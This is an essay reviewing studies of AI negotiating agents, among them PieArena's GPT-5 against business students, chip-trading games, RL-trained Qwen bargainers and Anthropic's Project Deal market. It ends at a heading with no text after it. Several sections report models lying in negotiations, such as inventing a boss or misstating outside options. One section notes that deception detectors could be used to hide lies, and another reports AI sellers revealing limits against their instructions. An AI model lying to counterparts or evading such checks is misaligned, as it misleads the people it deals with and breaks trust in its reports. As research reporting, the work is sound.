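The bait is how attractive the offer looks, the switch is what the recipient would lose if betrayed, and the edge is what the sender would gain by deceiving them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that France expects a score of 20% from its own plan and 25% from going along with Italy's proposal, but only 12% if Italy then breaks its promise. The bait is 5 points and the switch is 13. If France's cooperation would raise Italy's score from 18% to 22% when Italy breaks its promise, the edge is 4. A small neural network flags messages based on these three numbers and the wording.

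Wongkamjan and colleagues tested the checker on 1,000 messages from games between people who had marked their own lies. Of these messages, 80 were lies. The checker flagged 20 messages, 19 of which were lies, so 95% of its flags were correct, but it caught only 24% of the lies. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model given the same board and Cicero's predicted moves, flagged almost half of all messages. Only 9.5% of those were lies, barely better than the 8% expected from picking at random. Because the model is so small, its result is a poor guide to what the best current models could do.

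The checker was less accurate on a larger set of games that included Cicero. People compared the flagged promises with the senders' moves and found that 73% of the flags were correct. Wongkamjan and colleagues have not tested it with live players, so it is unclear whether people would heed its warnings.

If this checker flags a message, the person receiving the offer has a good reason to ask for a guarantee or change the terms. A missing flag is little reassurance, because 6.2% of the messages the checker let through in the test (61 of 980) were lies, compared with 8% of all messages.

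Most of the lies it missed did not contain a clear proposal about moves. This is a serious weakness outside Diplomacy, where many useful lies are about facts. The house seller who falsely claims to have a $480,000 bid makes no promise that a checker could test. In business, a checker would also need reliable estimates of what each side stands to gain, and most deals have no equivalent of Cicero's planner.

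A dishonest negotiator could use the same method to test proposals before sending them and drop those likely to raise suspicion. Wongkamjan and colleagues acknowledge that work on detection may help future systems hide deception. A side with a much stronger model may be able to predict what the other side's checker will flag.

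## GPT-5 against trained business students

An AI adviser helps only as far as a person acts on its suggestions, but in *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues, from Yale and elsewhere, had GPT-5 write its own messages to students who were finishing a negotiation course at a business school. GPT-5 won better terms than the students when price was the only issue, but not when the two sides had seven terms to settle. These results don't fully support the researchers' claim, in a post on the forum LessWrong, *PieArena language agents negotiating against Yale MBAs*, that their agents "outperform trained Yale MBAs in negotiation".

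### How the exercises worked

Each side received private instructions explaining what it wanted, what each term was worth to it and what it would get if the talks failed (its outside option). The two sides then typed messages for up to six rounds. To close a deal, one side submitted the full terms, and the other either confirmed them or reported a misunderstanding. If the rounds ran out, each side got its outside option. Software calculated the gains from the recorded terms. Students were told in the invitation that they would negotiate with a chatbot.

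In some sessions GPT-5 worked inside a harness, which is software that adds extra steps around a model. Before each message, the harness prompted GPT-5 to privately update a summary of both sides' offers, the best package the other side had proposed, and how much each issue seemed to matter to them. GPT-5 rated an issue high if the other side kept resisting on it and low if they gave way easily, and it had to mark which ratings were guesses. It then privately planned its next message, with instructions to open ambitiously, trade things it valued little for things it valued more, and hold the other side to any better offer they had made earlier.

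Suppose a job candidate twice refuses an early start date but gives up a week of holiday without complaint. The summary would list the start date as a high priority for the candidate and the holiday as a low one. If a late start matters little to the employer, the plan might be to offer it in return for a lower salary.

### Haggling over a property

In the first exercise, Main Street, the students sold a small apartment building to GPT-5. The two sides negotiated only the price, and the surplus was always $200,000. The students did the exercise during their final lecture, and 82 of the 89 sessions ended in a deal. Zhu and colleagues randomly selected 68 of those deals for their main analysis, so that half used the harness and each side spoke first equally often.

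GPT-5 gained $120,551 on average, or 60.3% of the surplus, and the students gained $79,449.

| Exercise | Sessions | GPT-5's share | Students' share | p-value against an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property sale, no harness | 34 | 58.1% | 41.9% | 0.019 |
| Property sale, harness | 34 | 62.4% | 37.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Job offer, harness | 40 | 46.2% | 53.8% | 0.40 |

GPT-5 did not need the harness's extra steps to beat the students on price in the property sale. When Zhu and colleagues directly compared its gains with and without the harness, the difference of about $8,500 could easily have been chance (p = 0.21), so the two p-values for the sale make the harness look more important than it was.

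The main analysis leaves out the seven sessions that failed, and a hard bargainer may lose some deals by asking for too much. If the 68 deals are typical, counting the failures as zero gains would lower GPT-5's average to about $111,000. That is still more than the $100,000 it would have made by splitting every surplus evenly and never losing a deal.

A bigger problem is that the students always sold and GPT-5 always bought. Zhu and colleagues did not have students negotiate this sale with each other, so they could only compare GPT-5's share with an even split. That comparison is fair if the two roles are equally strong, but the buyer wanted the building to complete a larger plot. The most it would pay may have been well above what the building was worth to anyone else. A seller thinking of ordinary market prices might have asked for too little, whether GPT-5 or a student was buying.

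The researchers' tournament between AI models suggests that GPT-5's role doesn't fully explain its result against the students. Every model played both roles equally often, and in a different exercise about a single price, GPT-5 took 63.1% of the surplus from the other models. It probably had an edge over the students on price, though perhaps a smaller one than 60.3% suggests.

### A job offer with seven terms

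In the second exercise, Hire Talent, a recruiter and a candidate for a senior marketing job negotiated over start date, location, salary, remote work, signing bonus, holiday and a special assignment that was possible with only one of the start dates. Each side had its own points system. Their interests conflicted on start date and salary, but both could gain by each conceding terms that mattered more to the other. Students took either role, and GPT-5 always used the harness. The students did this exercise in their own time as a final assignment after the course's last lecture, and had just been coached on negotiating several issues at once.

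Of 55 sessions, 51 ended in a deal, and the main analysis used 40 of them. Students averaged 28,388 points above their outside option, and GPT-5 averaged 22,682 above its own. The students' 53.8% share was not significantly different from half. The 95% confidence interval of 44.5% to 62.9% is consistent with anything from a small lead by GPT-5 to a lead by the students as large as GPT-5's in the property sale.

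Zhu and colleagues interpret this only as no evidence of a medium or larger difference. The smallest difference they could reliably detect in this exercise works out to a split of about 64 to 36, so the study could have missed a smaller advantage for either side. In their Bayesian test, the data were about three times as likely if the two sides were equally good as if one was better, which is only moderate support for a tie.

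Against the other models, GPT-5 with the harness took 60.3% of the surplus both on price alone and in exercises with several issues, which is evidence against the explanation that it is better at haggling than at complicated deals. The students' circumstances also changed. They had fresh coaching on this kind of deal and as much time as they wanted, and because they worked at home, they may have used notes or another chatbot. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and measuring the effect of the coaching would require a group without it.

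### Pairs of students and pairs of models

Zhu and colleagues used a third exercise, SnyderMed, to test whether GPT-5 creates more value than a person would, which the other two don't show. In SnyderMed, a firm hires a short-term consultant. As noted earlier, student pairs achieved 87.4% of the possible surplus and GPT-5 pairs 96.0%. The students missed about $9,000 of a possible $71,500, and the GPT-5 pairs missed about $3,000. The GPT-5 average leaves out one of the 20 pairs, which failed to reach a deal. Counting that pair as zero would lower GPT-5's result to about 91%, still above the students'.

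This comparison favours the models in one respect. Two copies of GPT-5 have the same habits, so they may easily understand each other's suggestions. GPT-5 might not do as well at finding trades with a person who thinks differently. The job offer exercise could have tested this, but there were no student pairs for comparison.

Most of the other models did not beat the students. Without the harness, three of 13 models created significantly more value than student pairs, and six created significantly less. With it, five did better and none did significantly worse. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80.0% to 90.3%, while GPT-5 rose only from 96.0% to 97.0%. When Zhu and colleagues tested the summary step alone on 12 models, it significantly helped three. Adding the planning step raised that to six.

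The harness consists mainly of two prompts, which the researchers printed in full, so anyone could add them to a publicly available model. A party facing a private AI negotiator could therefore probably match much of its skill at creating value by giving an ordinary model better instructions. The harness did less to close the gap on price, where GPT-5 remained the strongest model.

### How the models ranked

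Zhu and colleagues began with 326 models and kept the 232 that responded reliably. They then gave each model a case in which no deal was possible. A buyer wanted to turn a prominent family's home into a commercial development and keep the plan secret, while the family would sell only if the house stayed residential and the buyer disclosed everything. Each model played both sides six times, and the researchers removed 83 models that failed to walk away in at least one run. After further checks and the addition of newer models, 13 remained.

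Each of the 13 played every other model in both roles, in three exercises. One was about the price of an emergency tree removal, one was about a licence for a medical compound, and the third was the job offer. To rank the models, the researchers estimated a skill score for each from the gap between the two sides' surplus shares. The expected gap between models A and B is

gap = tanh((skill of A − skill of B + first-speaker effect + role effect)/2)

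The tanh function keeps the gap between −1 and 1, since neither side can take more than the whole surplus. The gap is zero if A and B are equally skilled and neither the role nor speaking first makes a difference. The role effect separates a negotiator's skill from the advantage of having an easier role. The property sale with students lacks this adjustment.

The table shows results without the harness for some of the models. Surplus shares are averages over the deals each model made, and the last two columns come from AI judges that read the transcripts.

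| Model | Share, all exercises | Share, price only | Share, several issues | Lies per 100 messages | Reputation (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 63.1% | 55.7% | 23 | 64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 55.3% | 55.7% | 55.1% | 18 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54.7% | 52.1% | 56.1% | 40 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.2% | 44.7% | 58.9% | 27 | 63 |
| Grok 4 | 52.1% | 52.8% | 51.7% | 11 | 61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.2% | 51.0% | 49.8% | 34 | 64 |
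| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49.6% | 41.7% | 53.6% | 32 | 62 |
| o4-mini | 41.4% | 51.3% | 36.5% | 20 | 58 |

Models that negotiated well on price did not necessarily negotiate well on several issues. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best model when there were several issues but one of the worst on price, and o4-mini had the opposite pattern. Newer models were not always better negotiators either. GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-5, worked out the value of its deals perfectly but took eight points less of the surplus than GPT-5 did. A company with an unreleased model would therefore have to test how well it negotiates, rather than assume it negotiates better because it is more capable in general.

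Arithmetic mattered surprisingly little. GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its own deal only 5.4% of the time, yet it took 48.1% of the surplus. However, it sometimes accepted deals worse than its outside option, which GPT-5 never did.

### Lying and reputation

Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5 compare the tournament transcripts with each side's private instructions to find lies. To count as lying, a negotiator had to make a false statement of fact, for example by inventing a boss who had refused a price, misstating an outside option or denying a rule that applied. Vague remarks such as "the budget is tight" and ambitious offers did not count.

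On this measure, Google's Gemini 3 Pro lied most, with about 40 lies per 100 messages, and xAI's Grok models were among the most honest. Many models lied more when price was the only issue being negotiated. The rate for o4-mini rose from 6.4 lies per 100 messages in negotiations over several issues to 46.8 in those over price alone, and the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 23.3 to 50.4. The researchers suggest that a price negotiation gives the other side little to check, so much of the persuasion consists of stories about costs, urgency and other quotes.

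The judging is imprecise. Eight AI judges agreed with one another only weakly about lies. GPT-5 came closest to two human annotators, with a correlation of 0.76 on 96 transcripts. The annotators' judgments had a correlation of only 0.64 with each other. Large differences between models are therefore more reliable than small ones.

The researchers also tested whether lying wins a negotiator a larger share of the surplus. They ran a regression on 3,270 deals between AI models in the two exercises with several issues. It predicts one side's share from four differences between the sides: how often they lied, their reputation, their arithmetic, and whether they recorded the deal in the correct format. It also controls for the exercise, the harness and which model was on each side, so the result does not simply reflect strong models that happen to lie a lot.

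A side that told one more lie per message than its opponent took 3.2 percentage points more of the surplus (p = 0.001), a small gain for a very large gap in lying. For a typical gap of one standard deviation between opponents, the gain was 1.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 differed by about 0.17 lies per message, which would be a gain of around half a point.

This does not show that the lies caused the gain. A model that pushes hard in a particular negotiation may both lie more and concede less, and conceding less could earn the extra surplus. The regression covers only completed deals, so it leaves out negotiations that collapsed because of a lie. It also provides no evidence about deals with people, or about bargaining over a single price, where lies were more common.

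GPT-5's results in the price exercise are a reason to doubt that lying explains its edge. With the harness, its lie rate there fell from 29 to 13 per 100 messages, but its surplus share fell only from 63.1% to 60.3%. In negotiations over several issues, however, the harness raised both its lie rate and its share. The lie rates all come from the tournament, so they don't show how often GPT-5 lied to the students.

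The reputation scores came from another AI judge, GPT-5.2, which rated each side's integrity, reliability, fairness, collaboration and conduct. Unlike the lie judge, it could not see the private instructions, so it had roughly the same information as the person across the table. Lies that could not be detected did little harm to a model's reputation. The judge gave its highest average score to GPT-5.2, which told about one lie in every three messages. The researchers found that judges from the GPT family favoured their own models by only about one point in 100, which would not change the general picture.

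In the regression, negotiators with a better reputation than their opponent got a smaller share of the surplus, by about 1.8 points for a typical gap in reputation. The reputation itself probably didn't hurt them, because the judge gave credit for disclosing weaknesses and acknowledging the other side's costs, and negotiators who do those things are likely to concede more. The talks also took place only once, so a good reputation couldn't help in a later deal.

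### From the classroom to real deals

The students had less reason to push for good terms than someone selling a building. They received participation credit and individual feedback, wrote a journal about their negotiation, and could win a $200 lottery. Zhu and colleagues answer the worry that these rewards were small by citing Camerer and Hogarth's review of 74 experiments, which found that the size of financial incentives made no substantial difference to average behaviour in bargaining. But the lottery was for students who completed a deal, however bad the terms, which gave them a reason to accept a poor offer rather than walk away.

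It is harder to settle whether students can stand in for professionals. The researchers rely on Herbst and Schwarz, who found that professional negotiators did not significantly outperform students with some training. But finding no significant difference doesn't show that the two groups are equal, as the job offer results illustrate. A professional's advantage may also come from knowing an industry, its usual terms and the people involved, whereas a short written case gives everyone the same information. The claim about "Yale MBAs" is also loose, since Zhu and colleagues list only 28 of the 68 students in the property sale and 18 of the 40 in the job offer exercise as MBA students.

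The format suited a language model because six rounds of typed messages left out tone of voice, silences and private conversations, and gave neither side time to investigate the other's claims. A buyer of a real building would inspect it, and a seller could ask for proof of funds. In a deal that takes months, lawyers and bankers would check most important claims, so bluffing would be riskier than in this tournament.

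The instructions also told both sides exactly what everything was worth. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that people often can't state their preferences as exact values, especially when they must weigh money against something like safety. An AI agent can maximize its score on a points table better than a tired person can, but a founder selling part of a company may not know how much control is worth to her until someone asks her to give it up. An agent bargaining for her would have to find that out first.

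The results with people also come from a single model. Later models may do better, but that isn't certain, since GPT-5.2 did worse in the tournament. The price experiment needs to be repeated with students on both sides of the sale, particularly since AI has only matched or trailed people in some other bargaining experiments.

Even if GPT-5's edge on price came entirely from skill, a modest improvement in the seller's outside option would cancel it. Suppose a student seller takes 39.7% of the surplus above her outside option. With no rival bid, she makes $79,449, about $20,500 less than an even split would give her. If another buyer offers her $34,000 more than her minimum price, only $166,000 is left to bargain over. Her 39.7% share of that is about $66,000, which brings her total to roughly $100,000. This calculation uses the formula from the house sale. Under Binmore and colleagues' stricter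 view of outside options, she would need a rival bid about $100,000 above her minimum to do as well.

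## Bargaining experiments in which AI matched or trailed people

GPT-5 beat students on price, but in three other experiments models only matched people or did worse. Two of the three used older or smaller models and never had a person bargain against a model. They measured how well people bargain with other people and how well models bargain with other models, and an agent that gives away too much can score well on that measure.

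### Trading chips without talking

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared people, language models and a purpose-built statistical agent in the three-player chip game that *Choose Your Agent* also used. The study recruited 216 Americans online. Each player started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone, so it served as money, while each player had a private value for each other colour, between 10 cents and $1. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, selling it to the second player for green chips creates 70 cents of value for the two to share.

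Players could not send messages, so they could not persuade or bluff in words. They kept their gains in cash, plus a $4 fee. Qian and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with groups of a single kind of AI.

The statistical agent keeps track of every value that the other players might place on their chips, and assumes that they accept any trade that leaves them better off. It proposes the trade that maximises

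chance that someone accepts × its own gain

and then strikes out the values that the responses rule out. Suppose a blue chip is worth 20 cents to the agent, and it knows nothing yet about the other players. Offering ten blue chips for ten green ones would gain it $3. There is an 80% chance that at least one of the others values blue above 50 cents and accepts, so the proposal is worth $2.41 on average. Asking for only six green chips would succeed 95% of the time but gain just $1. If both players refuse the first offer, neither can value blue above 50 cents, and the agent's best next request for the ten chips is seven green ones.

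The table gives each group's total gain as a share of the largest possible surplus. The last column shows what proposers gained on average from an accepted trade in the three-colour game.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours | Proposer's gain per trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% | $1.21 |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% | $0.44 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% | $0.33 |
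| Statistical agent | 74% | 80% | 73% | $3.17 |

In games with two colours, none of the AI groups differed significantly from people. With three or four, the statistical agent did clearly better than people, Gemini 1.5 Pro did clearly worse, and GPT-4o did about as well. A longer prompt that had the model draft several proposals and pick one lifted GPT-4o above people in the three-colour game (64% versus 59%) but made little difference otherwise.

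GPT-4o reached the same total as people but traded more generously. In its accepted trades it gave 1.77 chips for each chip it received, while people swapped them almost one for one. This generosity doesn't reduce a group's total, because the chips one copy of GPT-4o gives up go to another copy. GPT-4o would probably do worse against an opponent that asks for more than it gives. Qian and colleagues warn that such models could "systematically over-compromise" in competitive settings, but they did not test one against a tougher opponent.

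The statistical agent also benefited from playing against copies of itself. It assumes that other players accept any gain, however small, and its copies do. People may refuse a small gain that seems unfair, and each refusal would lead the agent to misjudge how much they value their chips. Its 80% therefore measures how much surplus good calculation can find when no one rejects an offer for being lopsided.

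Like the student pairs and GPT-5 pairs in *PieArena*, these groups show how much value each kind of player creates, not whether GPT-4o would beat a person. Both language models date from May 2024. Qian and colleagues also tried two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which did worse. About 90% of these models' proposals swapped one chip for one other chip, which gains little. The setup may explain part of their poor performance, since people in *Choose Your Agent* got useful offers from Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same game.

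### Wholesale contracts

In an experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), people playing retailers bargained with models playing suppliers over a wholesale price and a quantity. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) summarises the experiment.

In most versions of the experiment, the outcomes resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The exception was when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers. In that case, the AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices and a larger share of the surplus.

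Stock risk makes a retailer's decision harder. A shop that buys 100 coats at $60 and sells them at $100 makes $4,000 if they all sell, but only $1,000 if 70 do. A retailer who underestimates that risk will agree to too high a price. If the two sides can exchange only numbers, the retailer also can't explain why the price should be lower to reflect the risk. That may be why the AI suppliers gained only when the retailer faced stock risk and the bargaining was limited to numbers. A simpler explanation is also possible: models may concede more readily in conversation than when exchanging only numbers.

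This result is mixed for a company considering an AI negotiator. The models did about as well as people, and better in one setting, but the advantage disappeared when the contract terms or the form of the talks changed. The comparison is also less exact than a direct trial because it uses established benchmarks from talks between people.

### How models concede

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) looked at the path of offers as well as the final price. It used a house sale from a 2023 experiment with people, with an asking price of $240,000. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, which left a surplus of $10,000. Each of four small OpenAI models negotiated the sale against itself 100 times.

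Shah and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to each side's offers:

offer at turn x = d + b × tanh(a × x − c)

Here d is the level around which the offers move, b is half the total distance they travel, a is how fast they move, and c sets when the main move comes. Two measures follow from the curve. Burstiness is the speed of the fastest concession, which they calculate as a × b after rescaling both numbers to lie between 0 and 1. The Concession-Rigidity Index is

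1 − 1.32/(|a| × T)

where T is the number of turns. The quantity 1.32/|a| is the time between the two points where the curve bends most sharply, which is when most of the conceding happens. An index near 1 describes a bargainer who holds still, concedes in a short burst and holds still again. An index near 0 describes steady concessions throughout.

Human buyers had an index of 0.64 over an average of 5.6 turns, so their main move took about two turns. As a buyer, GPT-4.1 mini had an index of 0.008 over five turns, so it conceded steadily throughout.

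| Bargainers | Median price | Seller's surplus share | Burstiness (buyer, seller) | Rigidity (buyer, seller) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | 50% | 0.39, 0.51 | 0.64, 0.72 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | $228,500 | 35% | 0.29, 0.49 | 0.39, 0.61 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | 13% | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.11, 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.18, 0.47 | 0.008, 0.58 |
| GPT-4o mini | $225,000 | 0% | 0.27, 0.51 | 0.22, 0.74 |

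The AI sellers conceded in much the same pattern as human sellers. The AI buyers did not, yet they came out ahead. People split the surplus evenly, while two of the models agreed on the lowest price the seller could accept. Several AI sellers revealed their lowest acceptable price early, against their instructions. So a concession pattern unlike a person's is not necessarily a bad one, and these two measures describe style better than skill.

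The fitted values may also owe a lot to chance, because a curve with four adjustable parameters will pass close to almost any five or six offers. Shah and colleagues also describe the index as the fraction of turns in which a bargainer refuses to move, which is a different quantity.

Every model opened at $225,000 when playing the buyer, which Shah and colleagues interpret as a failure to infer how much room there was to bargain. But the buyer instructions they print for a later part of the study give $225,000 as the target price. If the main experiment used the same wording, the models were opening at the target they had been given.

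That later part matters more for the question of leverage. Shah and colleagues rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong buyer had several similar houses to choose from and was in no hurry. A weak buyer lived in an apartment with young children and had no other leads. The reservation prices stayed the same, so only the pressure to agree changed.

The models barely responded. When the instructions included details of the house, GPT-4o mini settled at $225,000 and GPT-4.1 nano at or just below $235,000 in all six versions. With o4-mini on both sides, a strong buyer paid the full $235,000. A human negotiator with other houses to choose from would be expected to use them to bargain, and an agent that ignores its alternatives gives up the main source of good terms. Shah and colleagues had no human results for these versions, so they can't say how far people would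 have shifted the price.

In the transcripts, about 30% of the strategies people used involved listening closely and asking questions, compared with under 5% for every model. Some models made up an outside option more often than people did, with o4-mini at 7% and people at 3%.

### Whether the weaknesses last

Shah and colleagues conclude that the ability to negotiate "does not improve with better models". Their evidence can't support that, because all four models they tested were small and from one company. In the *PieArena* tournament, GPT-5, a larger and later model than o4-mini, took a much larger share of the surplus.

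Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, also found that more capable models do better, at least at creating value. They ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The buyer knew whether demand for a product was high or low, the seller didn't, and they bargained over the quantity and total payment. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time.

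These results suggest that the failures in the chip game and the house sale were partly specific to the models of 2024 and early 2025. Newer models don't always do better, though, since GPT-5.2 claimed less than GPT-5 in the same tournament. A habit of agreeing may persist through several generations if developers keep rewarding models for being helpful and pleasant, and a company that wanted a strong negotiator might have to train it out.

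### Training a model to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues tried this with two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which have about 8 and 14 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The training had two stages.

In the first, the Qwen models learned by imitating a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, which negotiated with itself over products from Craigslist and Amazon. Bergemann and colleagues filtered the transcripts, split them into turns, and trained the Qwen models to produce each turn from everything before it.

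The second stage was reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error against a score. The Qwen models bargained with GPT-4.1, sometimes as buyer and sometimes as seller. For each item, the model negotiated eight times, and each attempt received the reward

R = 0.5 × (valid messages) + 0.5 × (working commands) + 0.5 × (consistent offers) + surplus share

where every term lies between 0 and 1. An attempt with no deal scored zero on the last term. The training compared the eight attempts and made the model more likely to repeat those that beat the group's average. This makes the comparison fair, because a seller with a wide bargaining range will do well even if it bargains badly.

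Bergemann and colleagues tested each version in 800 negotiations per role against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which the models had not faced in training. Imitation raised the surplus share in every comparison, by 15 to 40 percentage points. When the smaller model was the buyer, its share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% against GPT-4.1 and from 11.2% to 36.1% against o3-mini. The gain was largest on cheap items, where the bargaining range is narrow. In the cheapest fifth of items, its share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. Since o3-mini was new to it, the model had probably learned to scale its offers to an item's value rather than to memorise prices.

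In most cases where the terms improved, the model closed fewer deals. As a seller against GPT-4.1, the larger model closed 97.3% of possible deals before imitation training and 49.3% after. The better terms did not make up for the lost deals. Before training, it took 39.4% of the surplus in the deals it closed, or about 38% if lost deals count as zero. Imitation-trained sellers took between 51% and 68% in the deals they closed, but even at 68%, the larger model would average only about 34% with lost deals counted as zero.

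Reinforcement learning then undid most of the change. As a seller, the larger model again closed 99% of possible deals and got 40.2% of the surplus, about where it had started. The smaller model's share as a buyer against GPT-4.1 fell to 20.4%, slightly below its share before any training.

Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which is zero both for walking away from a bad deal and for accepting one at a loss. Only closing a deal can earn a reward, so the model learns to close. This fits how the smaller model behaved as a seller when no price could benefit both sides. Before training, it accepted a losing deal against o3-mini in 4% of these cases. Imitation cut that to 0.25%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 6.5%. The larger model stayed at or below 0.25% throughout.

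The reward explains the bad deals better than it explains the lost surplus share. As a seller, the larger model did better by closing nearly every deal for 40% of the surplus than by holding out for more and losing half of them. But training didn't teach it to win a larger share while still closing nearly every deal, which is possible. OpenAI's o3, which won the tournament, took 77.0% of the surplus as a seller and closed 95.6% of the deals, after opening at about three times its own reservation price.

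Bergemann and colleagues propose penalising loss-making deals, training against several opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limits before rewarding it for surplus. Other researchers are working on the same problem. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) applies the method to a shopping game in which each of the buyer's replies contains a private thought, a short message and a formal action. *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) applies it to markets with several buyers.

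None of the trained Qwen models bargained with people. The best sign that specialised training can produce agents that beat people comes from an older kind of system. Bergemann and colleagues cite Green and Plunkett (2022), who trained neural networks on eBay's records of past haggling. The trained agents did better than human buyers by opening more aggressively and bargaining for longer. They exchanged only prices, so they could not be agreeable in conversation.

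## Project Deal: the stronger model against the weaker

*PieArena* and the tournament by Bergemann and colleagues set AI models against one another, but no person owned the goods or paid the price. Someone considering a private AI negotiator would also want to know how much they could lose if the other side had a stronger model. The closest test is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, opened a one-week market for staff in its San Francisco office, with AI agents doing all the trading.

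### How the market worked

Anthropic gave each of 69 volunteers $100 to spend, which it paid afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude first interviewed each volunteer for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how they wanted their agent to behave. Anthropic turned the answers into written instructions for that person's agent.

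The agents traded on Slack, the company's messaging system. Software cycled through them at random, and each agent could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal on its turn. They haggled in ordinary language with no set procedure, and their owners could not step in or approve anything.

One agent, trading for an employee called Rowan, advertised for a bike and said it could spend up to $100. Another agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike in need of repair for about $75. Rowan's agent pointed out the defects and offered $55, and they settled at $65. An experienced buyer would not start by revealing their budget, but the seller's agent did not use the information to hold out for more.

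Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one run, an all-Opus one, was real, and people brought in their goods and exchanged them afterward. Participants didn't learn which run was real, or that the models differed, until they had answered a survey. In the real run, the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items.

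Random assignment is the main strength of this design, because people with desirable belongings or sensible instructions were as likely to get the weak model as anyone else.

### What the better model was worth

The table shows the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 points | 0.057 |
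| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |

The first result, that people with Opus agents made about two more deals, is the best supported. People took part in about 5.7 deals per run on average, as buyer or seller, so two more is an increase of over a third. Some of these may be deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made, because once an Opus agent has bought a snowboard, no Haiku agent can buy it. The extra deals also benefit people only if they wanted them, and one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

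For prices, Anthropic had to allow for the fact that some items are worth more than others. Its regression covers all 782 deals from the four runs and in effect compares each item with itself, using the 161 items that sold at least twice:

price = item's own level + run effect + 2.68 × (seller has Opus) − 2.45 × (buyer has Opus)

Suppose an item would sell for $20 between two Haiku agents. An Opus seller facing a Haiku buyer would get $22.68, and a Haiku seller facing an Opus buyer would get $17.55. If both had Opus, the price would be $20.23, close to the original $20. The same happened to the executives in *When AI Joins the Table* when both sides had a model.

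A gap of around $2.50 is about an eighth of the mean price ($20.05) and a fifth of the median ($12). If each person bought and sold as often as in the real run, Opus would have been worth about $14 to them in better prices. The p-values imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly $0.30 to $5.10 for sellers and $0.50 to $4.40 for buyers, so the true effect could be trivial or twice the estimate. The effect on the chance of a sale just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

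Anthropic also reports that the average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller met a Haiku buyer, against $18.63 between two Opus agents. The $5.55 gap is more than twice what the regression predicts from a weaker buyer alone. The two averages cover different sets of items, which may explain most of the difference. Opus may also do particularly well against a weak opponent, which the regression can't show because it adds the effects of the seller's model and the buyer's model together.

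### Better haggling or better alternatives

An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same ruby for $35. Haiku asked for $40, and a buyer talked the price down. Opus asked for $60, and several buyers bid the price up.

So the ruby's seller did better partly because of rival bids, as the house seller with a $480,000 offer did. Opus may have attracted those bidders with a better advertisement, or they may have turned up by chance. Anthropic acknowledges that its regression can't separate better bargaining from finding better opportunities, since the agents chose whom to deal with. If Opus agents found better opportunities, the $2.68 and $2.45 overstate how much better they bargained with any given opponent.

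The source of the money makes no difference to the owner, but it affects how far the result carries over to other deals. In an office with 69 traders and hundreds of items, an agent that keeps track of every conversation can find another buyer in minutes. A better model can find few alternatives for a company that needs a particular chip supplier or a particular government's approval.

The broken folding bike is a cleaner example, because the buyer and seller were the same people each time. It sold for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did.

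### Whether the losers noticed

Anthropic asked the participants to rate their deals before it told them about the models. On a seven-point fairness scale with 4 in the middle, deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Opus users were 0.22 points more satisfied with their deals, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.38). Participants also ranked the four runs by what they bought and sold in each. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 the Haiku run.

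Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model didn't notice their disadvantage, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence on prices. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to favour Opus for the result to be significant, so the test would probably miss a moderate preference. Seventeen (61%) did favour Opus, as might happen if some people had noticed.

The fairness scale ran from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, the ratings of an Opus user's cheap purchases and expensive sales would cancel out, and the average would be close to 4 even if people thought every deal was lopsided.

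The conclusion is still plausible. Someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't see the sale at $65 that a better agent would have made. The survey showed these participants the results of all four runs, which is more than most sellers see, and they still showed no clear preference for Opus. They probably cared less about losing a few dollars than about ending up with something they liked. In a larger deal, the weaker side would have more reason to check and could pay an expert to estimate what the asset was worth.

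### Instructions to bargain hard

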